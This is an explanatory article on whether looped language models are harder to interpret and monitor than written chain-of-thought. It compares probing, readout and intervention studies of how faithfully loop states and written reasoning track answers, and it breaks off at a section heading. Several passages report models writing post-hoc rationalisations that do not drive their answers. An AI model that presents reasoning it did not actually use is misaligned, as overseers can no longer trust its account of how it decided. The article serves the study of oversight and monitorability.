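# Are looped language models harder to interpret than written chain-of-thought?

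## What looped models are, and what it means to interpret one

A looped language model is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models) that applies one block of its layers several times before producing each token. Researchers also call it a recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent model. The idea dates to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and stayed at modest scale for years. Since 2025 several groups have released looped models, most with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, and Fortune (2026) relayed reports in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the technique.

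Part of a looped model's reasoning happens in vectors of numbers and never appears as text. People disagree about whether this makes such a model harder to interpret than one that reasons in writing, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "interpret". It helps to understand first how looped models work.

### How a transformer produces a token

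An ordinary transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token of the input and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every position in the text: an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The vector at some position after some layer is the hidden state there. At the top of the stack an output head, in essence a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns the last hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$ into a probability for each possible next token:

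$$p(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i})=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_i)$$

Softmax rescales a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the new position.

At every layer, attention at the new position needs two vectors from each earlier position: a key, which determines how much weight that position gets, and a value, which is the content it contributes. The software stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The model therefore computes later tokens from both the earlier text and the cached vectors, but a person can read only the text.

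Written chain-of-thought uses the same machinery, but the model writes intermediate steps as ordinary tokens before the answer, and each token goes back in as input. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model engineering, gives the example of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then writes down 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again. Each token it writes allows one more pass through the whole stack of layers, starting at the first layer with the previous result available as text.

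In written chain-of-thought, little information passes from one step to the next through each token. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, for example, a hidden state consists of 2,048 numbers, but a single token carries at most about 15.6 bits because the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) says it "appears wasteful" to reduce compute-intensive internal reasoning to one word at a time. But this limit is useful to anyone who wants to oversee the model, because whatever passes through the tokens is text.

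### Running the block again

A looped model takes the output of its block and feeds it back to the bottom of the same block. If $f$ stands for the whole block and $t$ counts loops, then

$$h_{t+1}=f(h_t)$$

and $h_t$ is the loop state, the hidden vector at a position after loop $t$. When the last loop is over, the output head produces the token as usual. With a single loop this is just an ordinary transformer.

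Raschka illustrates looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. This makes 44 layer applications, and the 23rd reuses the weights of layer 1. Using the same parameters at several depths is called weight tying. It saves the memory that a second set of 22 layers would occupy, but almost no computation, since the model still runs 44 layers.

Looping does not shrink the KV cache either. Layer 1 receives a different input on its second pass, so it computes different keys and values, and the standard software keeps both sets. The cache then grows with the number of loops times the number of layers, which, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), makes high loop counts impractical on devices with little memory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Ouro family, tested whether a four-loop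 model could reuse caches across loops. Doing so while the model processed the prompt lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 10 points. While the model generated text, keeping only the last loop's cache barely changed the GSM8K score (78.85, against 78.92 with all four caches) and lowered the score on the harder MATH-500 by 2 points. Keeping only the first loop's cache reduced the GSM8K score to 18.73.

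Every loop state is an output of the same block, so a researcher can apply the output head after any loop and see which token the model would have emitted had it stopped there. The resulting probability distribution over tokens is a readout. The logit lens does something similar with the middle layers of ordinary transformers, but there the output head receives states it was not trained on. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that looped models need no such approximation. Ouro is the clearest case, since its training objective includes the prediction error after every loop. Still, a readout only gives a distribution over the next token and does not describe what the model is doing.

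Ouro also has an exit gate, a small trained component that assigns each loop a probability of being the right place to stop. Whoever runs the model sets a threshold, and the first loop at which the accumulated probability crosses it supplies the output. (In the released code, Raschka notes, the model computes all its loops anyway and selects afterwards.)

### Carry loops and re-read loops

Olszowiec and colleagues sort looped models by what happens to the prompt. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting state $h_0$. After that, the block works only on loop states, which must retain anything the model still needs from the prompt. Two examples are Ouro and LoopUS, which was converted from the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B.

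In a re-read loop the model receives the prompt again at every pass. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues built, has three parts: a prelude $P$ of two layers that encodes the prompt, a core block $R$ of four layers that loops, and a coda $C$ of two layers that ends in the output head. For a prompt $x$ and $T$ loops,

$$e=P(x),\qquad h_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad h_{t}=R(e,h_{t-1}),\qquad p=C(h_T).$$

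The loop starts from random noise and takes in the encoded prompt $e$ at each step. This design follows an analogy with gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Each of those steps needs the data, and if the procedure used the data only at the start, its result would depend on its starting point. With $e$ present at every step, training can push the model towards the same final state from any starting noise.

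There are several ways of putting $e$ in. Huginn glues it to the loop state and projects the doubled vector back to normal width, while other models simply add the two. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, rewrote the whole family as

$$h_{t+1}=\bar A h_t+\bar B e+\bar{\mathcal R}(h_t,e),$$

where $\bar A$ governs how much of the old state persists, $\bar B$ how strongly the prompt enters, and $\bar{\mathcal R}$ stands for everything non-linear that the attention and feed-forward steps do. They were trying to find out why looped models so often blow up in training. The runs that diverged had learned an $\bar A$ whose spectral radius (roughly, the factor by which repeated application ends up stretching a vector) was 1 or more. Their own model, also called Parcae, forces it below 1. As far as the linear part goes, then, the imprint of any earlier loop state in Parcae fades with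 each pass, and the prompt keeps arriving fresh.

Looped models also differ in how many loops they use during training. Zhu and colleagues settled on a fixed four loops for Ouro after eight made training unstable. Geiping and colleagues drew the number at random for Huginn, with a mean of 32, and Prairie and colleagues did the same for Parcae, with a mean of 8 in the 1.3-billion-parameter version. Varying the loop count trains the coda on states from many depths.

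The distinction affects how well a model tolerates noise in its state. Olszowiec and colleagues injected noise into the state as it entered the loop. Noise four times the size of the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text, while the re-read models were largely unaffected by noise fifty times its size. In a carry loop, damaging the state also damages the prompt. Findings about how loop states behave in Ouro may therefore not hold for Huginn, or vice versa.

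### Counting the depth

Unrolled depth is the number of layer applications per token, counting every repetition. For a model with $b$ layers in the block, $a$ layers outside it and $T$ loops, it is $a+bT$. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers, all in the block, and runs them 4 times, so its unrolled depth is $24\times4=96$. Huginn has 4 layers in the block and 4 outside, so 32 loops give $2+4\times32+2=132$. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other models whose layers Olszowiec and colleagues list.

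| Model | Loop | Layers in block | Other layers | Loops in training | Unrolled depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | 0 | 4 | 192 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 3 | up to 20 | up to 503 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 16 | 8 (mean) | 80 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 8 | 16 (mean) | 104 |
| Huginn | re-read | 4 | 4 | 32 (mean) | 132 |

Huginn shows how weakly a model's depth can depend on its parameter count. Its core block holds about 1.5 billion of the 3.5 billion parameters but accounts for 128 of the 132 layer applications.

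For Huginn, the operator can change the value in the last column. At 64 loops, the same weights give an unrolled depth of 260. Olszowiec and colleagues ran it at 16 loops, which gives 68. Two experiments on Huginn may therefore involve computations of quite different lengths, so it helps to check the loop counts before comparing them.

### What a loop is not

In a looped transformer, the recurrence runs through the depth of the network at a given position and ends once the model outputs the token. The word "recurrent" will therefore mislead readers who remember recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token and carry a hidden state from each position to the next, so that information can travel the length of a document without ever becoming text. As the September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes, the only hidden information that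 passes between positions in a looped transformer is the contents of the KV cache, as in ordinary transformers.

Coconut is a different case. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) took an ordinary model and let it skip the output head. In this "latent mode", as they call it, the last hidden state at one position becomes the input vector at the next, replacing the vector of a written token. They trained the model in stages, at each stage replacing one more written reasoning step with these vectors, which they call "continuous thoughts".

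*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) separates these designs by where they add computation. Written reasoning and Coconut both add positions to the sequence, which uses up context. A loop applies layers more times without lengthening the sequence. This matters for interpretation because Coconut's vectors replace written reasoning, whereas a looped model can still write out its reasoning, with the loop running as it computes each token.

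Raschka describes a mixed design from August 2026, the Full-bandwidth transformer, which combines the vector of each newly written token with the final hidden state of the previous one. The model still writes text, but it also passes hidden information from position to position. The findings about Ouro and Huginn may not apply to such a model.

### Loops and written reasoning together

A developer can combine looping with written chain-of-thought, as Ouro-Thinking does. Zhu and colleagues made it by further training Ouro on about 8.3 million examples, most of them mathematics and code and many drawn from collections of worked reasoning. It writes out long solutions and runs four loops for each token. Its performance depends on those loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 71.55% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with four loops, but only 2.22% when the researchers limited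 it to one.

Huginn can also write a chain-of-thought, and Geiping and colleagues say that looping is compatible with longer written reasoning. Raschka says that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a loop adds hidden computation before the next token just as additional layers would. He says a model with more passes may need to write fewer intermediate steps because it does some of that work in hidden computation, but he expects the same of any ordinary model that is made larger.

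So a looped reasoning model gives an observer two kinds of trace. The written trace may run to thousands of tokens, and each token also has a short series of loop states, four in Ouro. Even if one kind of trace is better, that need not be a reason to do without the other.

### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

People often use "interpretable" to mean readable, meaning that someone can translate the model's intermediate states into words. Written reasoning mostly meets this standard already because it consists of words. The readout turns loop states into tokens, but it is an open question whether those tokens form anything like a train of thought.

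Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace is the process that causes the answer. Zhu and colleagues count a process as faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the final answer. Their test is whether changing an intermediate state changes the answer accordingly. A post-hoc rationalisation fails this test because the model writes it to justify an answer that is in effect already fixed, and it can fail even if it is written in perfect English. Loop states could pass even if nobody can read them, since each one is an input to the next and so lies on the path to the answer by construction.

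Monitorability concerns an overseer, human or automated, and asks how well that overseer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from what it can observe of the reasoning. This is a more practical standard and in some ways a laxer one. A written trace that leaves out half of the real reasoning will still do its job if a plan to cheat tends to show up in the other half. Nor does the overseer have to rely on words. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state $h$, typically by computing

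$$\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from labelled examples and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. The property might be the model's eventual answer, or whether a request is harmful. Probes have two limits that matter here. Somebody has to know in advance what to look for and collect examples of it, which a readout does not require. And a successful probe establishes that the information is present in the state in a simple form. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate question.

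The most demanding sense is mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a network's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. Parcae provides a modest example by tracing a particular failure to $\bar A$, a quantity in the loop. Looping has a mixed effect on this work. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers of weights to understand, compared with 96 in an ordinary model of the same depth, but each layer runs four times on different inputs and may contribute something different each time.

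These four can vary independently. A probe could reliably detect deception without showing how the deception works. A complete account of how a model adds numbers might not help someone who has to decide quickly whether to shut down an agent. So when one person calls looped models more transparent than ordinary ones and another calls them opaque, both may be right, in different senses.

### Harder to interpret than what?

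The question is also ambiguous about what the looped model is being compared with. Its loop states can be compared with written reasoning, either its own or another model's. The looped model can also be compared with an unlooped one that has the same number of parameters, which for Ouro-1.4B is a 24-layer model that runs once. The looped model then does four times as much hidden computation in its layers per token, so it probably has more room for reasoning that is never written down. A third option is to compare it with an unlooped model of the same depth, which would have 96 distinct layers. Both models then take the same number of steps between one token and the next, but the looped one has only about a quarter of the layer weights. Someone could consistently think that a looped model is easier to interpret than an unlooped model of equal depth but harder to interpret than one with equally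 many parameters.

The dispute involves three arguments. The earliest comes from the 2025 Ouro paper, in which Zhu and colleagues claim that loop states follow the model's answer more faithfully than written reasoning does.

The other two appeared in September 2026, in the online discussion of the reports about Astra. A commenter argued that looping gives a transformer greater expressive capacity (the set of functions it can compute within a given size or depth), so it can do more without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives the weight-tying reply in an aside. It says that a 32-layer model that loops twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and guesses that the looped one is slightly easier, because tied weights constrain what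 it can express. The two arguments make the same comparison but differ on which model has greater expressive capacity.

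## The claim that loop states track the answer better than written reasoning

Zhu and colleagues write in the abstract of the Ouro paper that looping gives "reasoning traces more aligned with final outputs than explicit CoT", and in the conclusion they call Ouro's trace "causally faithful". They support these claims with an argument about where loop states occur in the computation and an experiment on pairs of questions. The argument applies equally well to the hidden states of any neural network, so it proves less than they claim. The experiment shows that Ouro's answers change from loop to loop, but a drift in how readily the model answers "yes" could produce similar figures.

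### From the causal path to faithfulness

Zhu and colleagues, as mentioned, require a faithful process to be procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer, so that altering an intermediate state changes the answer accordingly. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, and the text then rationalises that answer.
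2. In a looped model, the answer comes out of the chain of loop states $h^{(1)}\to h^{(2)}\to\cdots\to h^{(T)}$. Every transition does non-trivial computation, and the training objective applies to every loop.
3. This chain is therefore the causal path to the answer, and any text the model writes is optional.
4. Because training supervises each loop state directly, the readout of a loop state is a faithful snapshot of what the model represents at that point.
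5. So loop states are a more faithful trace than written reasoning.

A loop state's place on the causal path does not show that it is faithful. In an ordinary 24-layer transformer, the hidden state after layer 12 is on the path from prompt to answer, just as Ouro's state after loop 2 is. So are the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model that Zhu and colleagues use as their example of rationalisation. If being on the path were enough, every language model would already have a faithful trace. Written tokens are on the path too, since each one is fed back in as input. A model may make little use of a token it has written or of something its hidden state contains.

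*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reports a clear case of this in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model completed sentences about the capital of the country containing a given city, without writing the country's name. From layer 12 upwards, a probe could read the country from the hidden state at the prompt's last token with at least 0.92 accuracy. Yet replacing that whole state with one from another prompt didn't change the answer. The model had used the country at an earlier position, where replacing only the directions that encode it did change the answer. A probe can therefore read an intermediate result from a state even when the model doesn't use it there to produce the answer.

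Zhu and colleagues distinguish the loop state from the text decoded from it, which they call an instrumented readout and not the mechanism. The causal argument therefore covers only the states, which are lists of 2,048 numbers, while an observer who wants words has only the readouts. Training makes the readout a good guess at the next token, but the objective doesn't reward a readout for showing how the model arrived at that guess, so the "snapshot" is at most a snapshot of the current prediction. The objective also doesn't ensure that each loop improves on the last, as Zhu and colleagues note in a later passage on stopping early.

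### The missing intervention

The definition requires an intervention, but Zhu and colleagues say they "cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process". They instead use what they call an observational proxy, checking whether the prediction changes over successive loops.

Nothing in the architecture prevents manipulation, though. The noise that Olszowiec and colleagues injected into Ouro's starting state was already a crude form of it. Merin went further with Ouro-1.4B and tried to alter one particular intermediate value. The problems contained a sum $a+b$ that the model needed but never wrote down. Merin looked for the directions in the hidden state that carry this sum, replaced the component along those directions with the one from a partner problem, and checked whether the answer's last digit changed. It changed in 4% of pairs, against 0.3% when the replacement used random directions.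 Merin had set the bar for calling a value "used" at ten percentage points above random, so the question stays open. (The sum accounted for under 1% of the variance that remained after Merin removed other influences, and Merin could not distinguish it from the answer with the third number added back.)

Researchers have been making this kind of test stricter for written reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule computes the answer from the intermediate steps, such as adding up the item scores in a marking rubric, so every edit to a step implies exactly one new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) also uses interventions with a known target, and checks whether the answer flips to that target, not just whether accuracy falls. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a version for hidden states. It replaces the states at the reasoning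 tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and compares the damage with that from replacing the states at the same number of randomly chosen positions.

An equivalent experiment for Ouro would take two prompts with opposite provisional answers after loop 2, swap the part of the loop state that encodes the provisional answer, and check whether the answer at loop 4 changes accordingly. Swapping the whole state at every position would not test this. In a carry loop like Ouro's, only the loop states carry information about the prompt from one loop to the next, so a full swap would be equivalent to running the other prompt.

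### The experiment on question pairs

For the proxy, Zhu and colleagues used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset where the task is to judge whether two short questions mean the same thing. One example pairs a question about preparing for the Union Public Service Commission with one about preparing for the civil service. They chose the dataset because many of its pairs are ambiguous. They reason that if a model merely rationalises an answer it already has, its answer will not change as it thinks, even when the pair is ambiguous.

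They first looked at Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes its reasoning. A linear probe predicted the model's eventual answer with a ROC AUC of 0.99. To understand this measure, pick at random one item that the model ends up answering "yes" and one that it ends up answering "no". If $s$ is the probe's score, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{yes}})>s(x_{\text{no}})\big),$$

so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Zhu and colleagues infer that the thinking has almost no effect on the result. The inference only works if the probe reads the state before the reasoning starts, because a probe at the end of a finished trace could simply pick up an answer already on the page.

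Even then, the reasoning may still determine an answer that can be predicted in advance. A competent student's answer to 17 + 25 is predictable before the student starts adding, but the student still gets it by adding. The probe may also detect features of the input, such as how many words the two questions share, that consistently lead the reasoning to the same answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows this problem in Ouro itself. Ouro's hidden states predicted whether a coming answer would be correct, but across questions, a baseline that used only features of the question predicted it about as well.

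Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of each layer of Ouro-1.4B to predict the answer at loops 2, 3 and 4. Within a loop, the probes' AUC rises quickly, and the states predict that loop's own answer well. The AUC partly resets when the next loop begins, and the state at the end of one loop does not reliably predict the next loop's answer.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the labels from different loops over 1,000 question pairs. Loops 2 and 3 gave the same label for 551 pairs, and loops 2 and 4 for only 361. From loop 4 onwards, neighbouring loops agreed on nearly all 1,000. They offer two explanations for this agreement: the model was never trained beyond four loops, and its answer may be converging to a fixed point. They conclude that the disagreement up to loop 4 is what a faithful latent process should show.

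But a changing answer is weak evidence of reasoning. A model that chose its answer at random after each loop would give the same answer from one loop to the next on about half the pairs, and would easily pass this test. A model that found the right answer early and used the remaining loops to check it would fail. Zhu and colleagues also interpret a stable answer as rationalisation in Qwen but as convergence in Ouro after loop 4. Both interpretations may be right, but stability alone is not enough to distinguish rationalisation from convergence.

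The probe result is also weaker than it looks, because a linear probe can miss information that is present. Merin wrote sets of ten prompts that were identical except for one digit. A probe that worked on the differences within each set read the digit from Ouro-1.4B's state at the last prompt token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.97, so the digit was present. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, scored only 0.15 to 0.23, where chance is 0.10. Training on 5,249 questions raised the best single-prompt result to 0.36. A yes-or-no label may well be easier to find than a digit, so this does not overturn the Quora result. In a carry loop, though, the states at all positions after loop 2 together determine everything that follows, so the later answer is always implicit in them. The failed probe shows at most that the answer was not yet available in a simple form. That is still useful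 to know, because getting it into such a form takes computation.

### What 361 agreements out of 1,000 can mean

An agreement of 361 in 1,000 is strange for a two-label task, since two fair coins would agree about 500 times. Knowing how often each loop's label was "yes" would help in judging whether the low agreement is a sign of deliberation.

Suppose loop 2's label is "yes" for a share $p$ of the pairs and loop 4's for a share $q$, and suppose the labels are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. They agree when both are "yes" or both are "no", which happens at the rate

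$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.33$, this comes to $0.297+0.067=0.364$. If a model's label is "yes" for 90% of pairs at loop 2 and 33% at loop 4, the labels at those loops would therefore match on about 364 pairs in 1,000, even if they were independent. With a "yes" rate of 0.56 at loop 3, the labels at loops 2 and 3 would match on about 548, close to the 551 that Zhu and colleagues measured.

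The loops could also be closely related and still give these figures. Every loop could rank the pairs by similarity in exactly the same order, with only the cut-off for "yes" becoming stricter. Each "yes" at loop 4 would then already have been a "yes" at loop 2, and the agreement would be $1-(p-q)$. "Yes" rates of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.26 at the three loops would give 550 and 360.

Or the rates might stay level while the model does reverse itself on most pairs. The table compares the possibilities, with agreements counted per 1,000.

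| Scenario | Share of "yes" at loops 2, 3, 4 | Loops 2 and 3 | Loops 2 and 4 | Loops 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated labels, drifting lean | 0.90, 0.56, 0.33 | 548 | 364 | 480 |
| Same ranking, stricter cut-off | 0.90, 0.45, 0.26 | 550 | 360 | 810 |
| Level rates, reversed judgements | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 551 | 361 | 88 to 810 |

The two measured figures determine the range in the last cell. Loop 2 disagrees with loop 4 on 639 pairs and with loop 3 on 449, so loops 3 and 4 differ on at least 190. When loops 3 and 4 agree on a pair, either both match loop 2 or both differ from it, and similar counting gives the lower end of the range. Whatever the explanation, the last trained loop changed at least 19% of the labels.

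Reporting the share of "yes" at each loop would settle much of this. So would a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement that the two "yes" rates would produce by chance. For loops 2 and 4, kappa is about 0 if the labels are unrelated and about −0.28 if the model reverses itself at level rates. It does badly at recognising a moved cut-off, for which it comes out at only 0.08 although the rankings are identical. To catch that case, one would check how well loop 2's score for "yes" predicts loop 4's label, again with the ROC AUC, which does not depend on any cut-off. The probes of Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence here. If successive loops ranked the pairs alike, the state at the end of one loop should predict the next loop's label well, and they report that it does not.

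A preference for certain labels that shifts from loop to loop is a realistic concern. Luo and Yu (2026) studied Ouro-1.4B and Huginn in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. They point out that the observed sequence of answers depends on how the answers are scored, and that a preference for certain labels can change which answer scores highest. They also treat agreement with the last loop separately from accuracy.

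Accuracy matters because procedural correctness is half of the definition of faithfulness, and the Quora experiment does not test it. The agreement figure does put a limit on it. When two loops give different labels on a two-label task, exactly one of them is right, so the accuracies $a_2$ and $a_4$ must satisfy

$$a_2+a_4\le 1+A=1.361.$$

If loop 4 is right on 80% of the pairs, loop 2 can be right on at most 56%, which is little better than guessing. At best, the two loops average 68%. It is hard to call the sequence a correct procedure without knowing whether the later labels are more accurate than the earlier ones. Merin did measure accuracy by loop on arithmetic. When Ouro-1.4B answers GSM8K's school math problems directly, it gets 6.5% right after one loop and 23% after four, with nearly all of the gain at loop 2. If Quora followed the same pattern, the many label changes at loops 3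 and 4 would have improved accuracy little.

### Early readouts as a guide to the final answer

In the next section of the same paper, Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro's intermediate predictions as "well-aligned with the final answer distribution" and an early loop's output as a reliable proxy for the last loop's, which seems to contradict the Quora result. They propose two uses that depend on this similarity: speculative decoding, in which an early loop drafts several tokens with less computation and the last loop accepts or rejects them, and safety checks on the drafts. On the Quora pairs, loop 2's label differed from loop 4's 639 times in 1,000, so the opposite of loop 2's label would have been a better proxy.

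The two claims may be true of different tokens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that, on ordinary encyclopaedia text, Ouro's most likely token after loop 3 matches the final one 92% of the time. Many words in such text are easy to predict, while the Quora task tests a single token with closely matched alternatives. Early readouts could therefore predict the final token well in general but poorly when the alternatives are close.

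On any one token, however, Ouro cannot have both advantages. If the later loops overturn the early readout, that readout is a bad guide to what the model will output. If they don't, the proxy that Zhu and colleagues applied to Qwen would classify the later loops as rationalisation. The abstract's phrase "more aligned with final outputs" is also an odd description of the evidence, because the closest match with a final output in the experiment belongs to Qwen3-4B-Thinking (AUC 0.99), and Zhu and colleagues count that match against it.

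### How often written reasoning follows an early decision

There is much more evidence on the other half of the comparison, the claim that written reasoning tracks the answer poorly. That evidence supports the claim on some kinds of task and contradicts it on others.

Zhu and colleagues cite, among other work, a 2024 blog post by Kyle Cox. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning begins. The tasks were spotting anachronisms, judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, show the pattern well:

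| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUC of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe's predictions before the model writes its reasoning are less accurate when writing helps the model more. For the four smaller models, the probe's AUC on logical deduction was between 0.69 and 0.78.

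Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction has a causal effect. They added it to the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning, and the answers flipped more often than when they added an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The model often gave bad reasons for the flipped answers. In one case, it supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is good evidence that written reasoning can support a conclusion it did not produce. But they added the direction at every token of the reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction matters during the writing, not that the earlier hidden state had already determined the answer. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reasoning model, neither vector flipped many answers.

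They also edited the written reasoning. Replacing all of it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Inserting reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer had a larger effect. On anachronisms, the task where the early probes were nearly perfect, it flipped more than half of the answers in every model. A model can evidently do without its written reasoning and still follow that reasoning when someone changes it, so the text can still affect the answer after an early decision.

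A model's current answer can also be found without probes, by interrupting its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer from the first interruption to the last in 98% of cases when selecting a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions, 54% of cases when writing a search query, and only 19% of mathematical problems with numeric answers.

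On mathematics, a Qwen model of the same size as the one in the Ouro paper changes its answer in about four cases out of five, which counts as faithful reasoning under the proxy used by Zhu and colleagues. Datta and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of this proxy. On numeric problems, the answer switched 7.15 times per trace on average, but most switches reversed within a few sentences, and 1.64 remained when these short-lived changes were ignored. Ouro has only four loops, so noise can hardly be filtered out this way.

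The model often keeps writing long after the last switch. On the numeric problems, Qwen3-4B produced another 847 tokens on average, 43% of its reasoning. On harder sets, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the final switch. Datta and colleagues treat this text as explanation after the decision. Some of it must be, but a check that could have changed the answer and instead confirmed it would look the same in their data.

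Larger models show a similar division between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe can read from the hidden states with what a second language model can infer from the text so far. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The text is a performance to the extent that the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can. The paper measured this as the difference between the rates at which the two methods gain accuracy along the trace, so 0 means they improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller contrast between the tasks.

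Boppana and colleagues also found that moments of backtracking or sudden realisation in the text occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe registered a large shift in the model's leaning. These passages, at least, seem to report something real. (Ordinary linear probes performed near chance in this study. Only probes that pool information over many tokens could find the answer, which is another reason not to read much into a linear probe that fails.)

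The evidence so far concerns causal coupling. The most awkward evidence about procedural correctness comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace of the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm with exact rules, so software could check every step. Models trained on correct traces still often wrote invalid traces before giving correct paths. Other models, trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate without making the traces more valid.

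Intermediate tokens can thus improve an answer without meaning what a reader would take them to mean. The experiment used small models and a formal notation, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a large model reasoning in English. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether the tokens were valid, not whether the models depended on them. But if extra tokens can help for reasons unrelated to their apparent content, extra loops can too, so a readout that looks like a sensible intermediate step may not mean what it appears to mean.

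### Whether a similarity judgement is a fair test

Judging whether two short questions mean the same thing is closer to spotting an anachronism than to logical deduction. A capable model can probably do it immediately, and Cox, Datta, Boppana and their colleagues all find early decisions on such tasks. Given the table above, an AUC of 0.99 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is expected on a task where written reasoning adds nothing. It is weak evidence about how the same model reasons on a problem it could not solve without writing.

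Ambiguity does not help as much as Zhu and colleagues suggest. An ambiguous pair has no agreed series of steps from question to verdict, so nobody can say whether a trace is procedurally correct. Small irrelevant influences are also most likely to change a label when the case is borderline. A problem with known intermediate results is more useful for seeing reasoning change an answer.

The comparison is also mismatched because it sets a model that writes out its thinking before it answers against a base model that runs a few loops before producing a single token. The counterpart to Ouro's loops is Qwen's own layers, and an early layer of Qwen need not predict the answer any better than an early loop of Ouro does. Zhu and colleagues report that predictability within a loop resembles that in the version of Qwen that does not write out its thinking. Ouro-Thinking would be a better subject because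 it has both written reasoning and loop states. Researchers could give it problems on which writing raises its accuracy, alter a written step in some runs and the corresponding part of a loop state in others, and count how often the answer changes to the value that the alteration implies.

Merin's experiments come close to such a comparison, though they used different models and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to work out a value $b$, write it down, and use it to compute a second value $a$. When Merin changed the model's internal representation of the written $b$, the value of $a$ changed in 81% of pairs. In Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, the same kind of change to the unwritten sum changed the answer in 4%. The Qwen test was a control, which Merin considered almost certain to succeed because it altered the digit that the model was about to read. It still showed that a written step affected the result,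 while the comparable test of the looped model was inconclusive.

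## When a looped model settles its answer

Zhu and colleagues' argument for Ouro depends on the readout changing from loop to loop. If the first loop already produces the token that the model goes on to write, and later loops don't change it, all four readouts are the same and a reader learns little from them about how the model reached that token. Ouro's label changed often between loops on the Quora pairs, but in ordinary generated text, most tokens do not change after the first loop.

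### The decision loop

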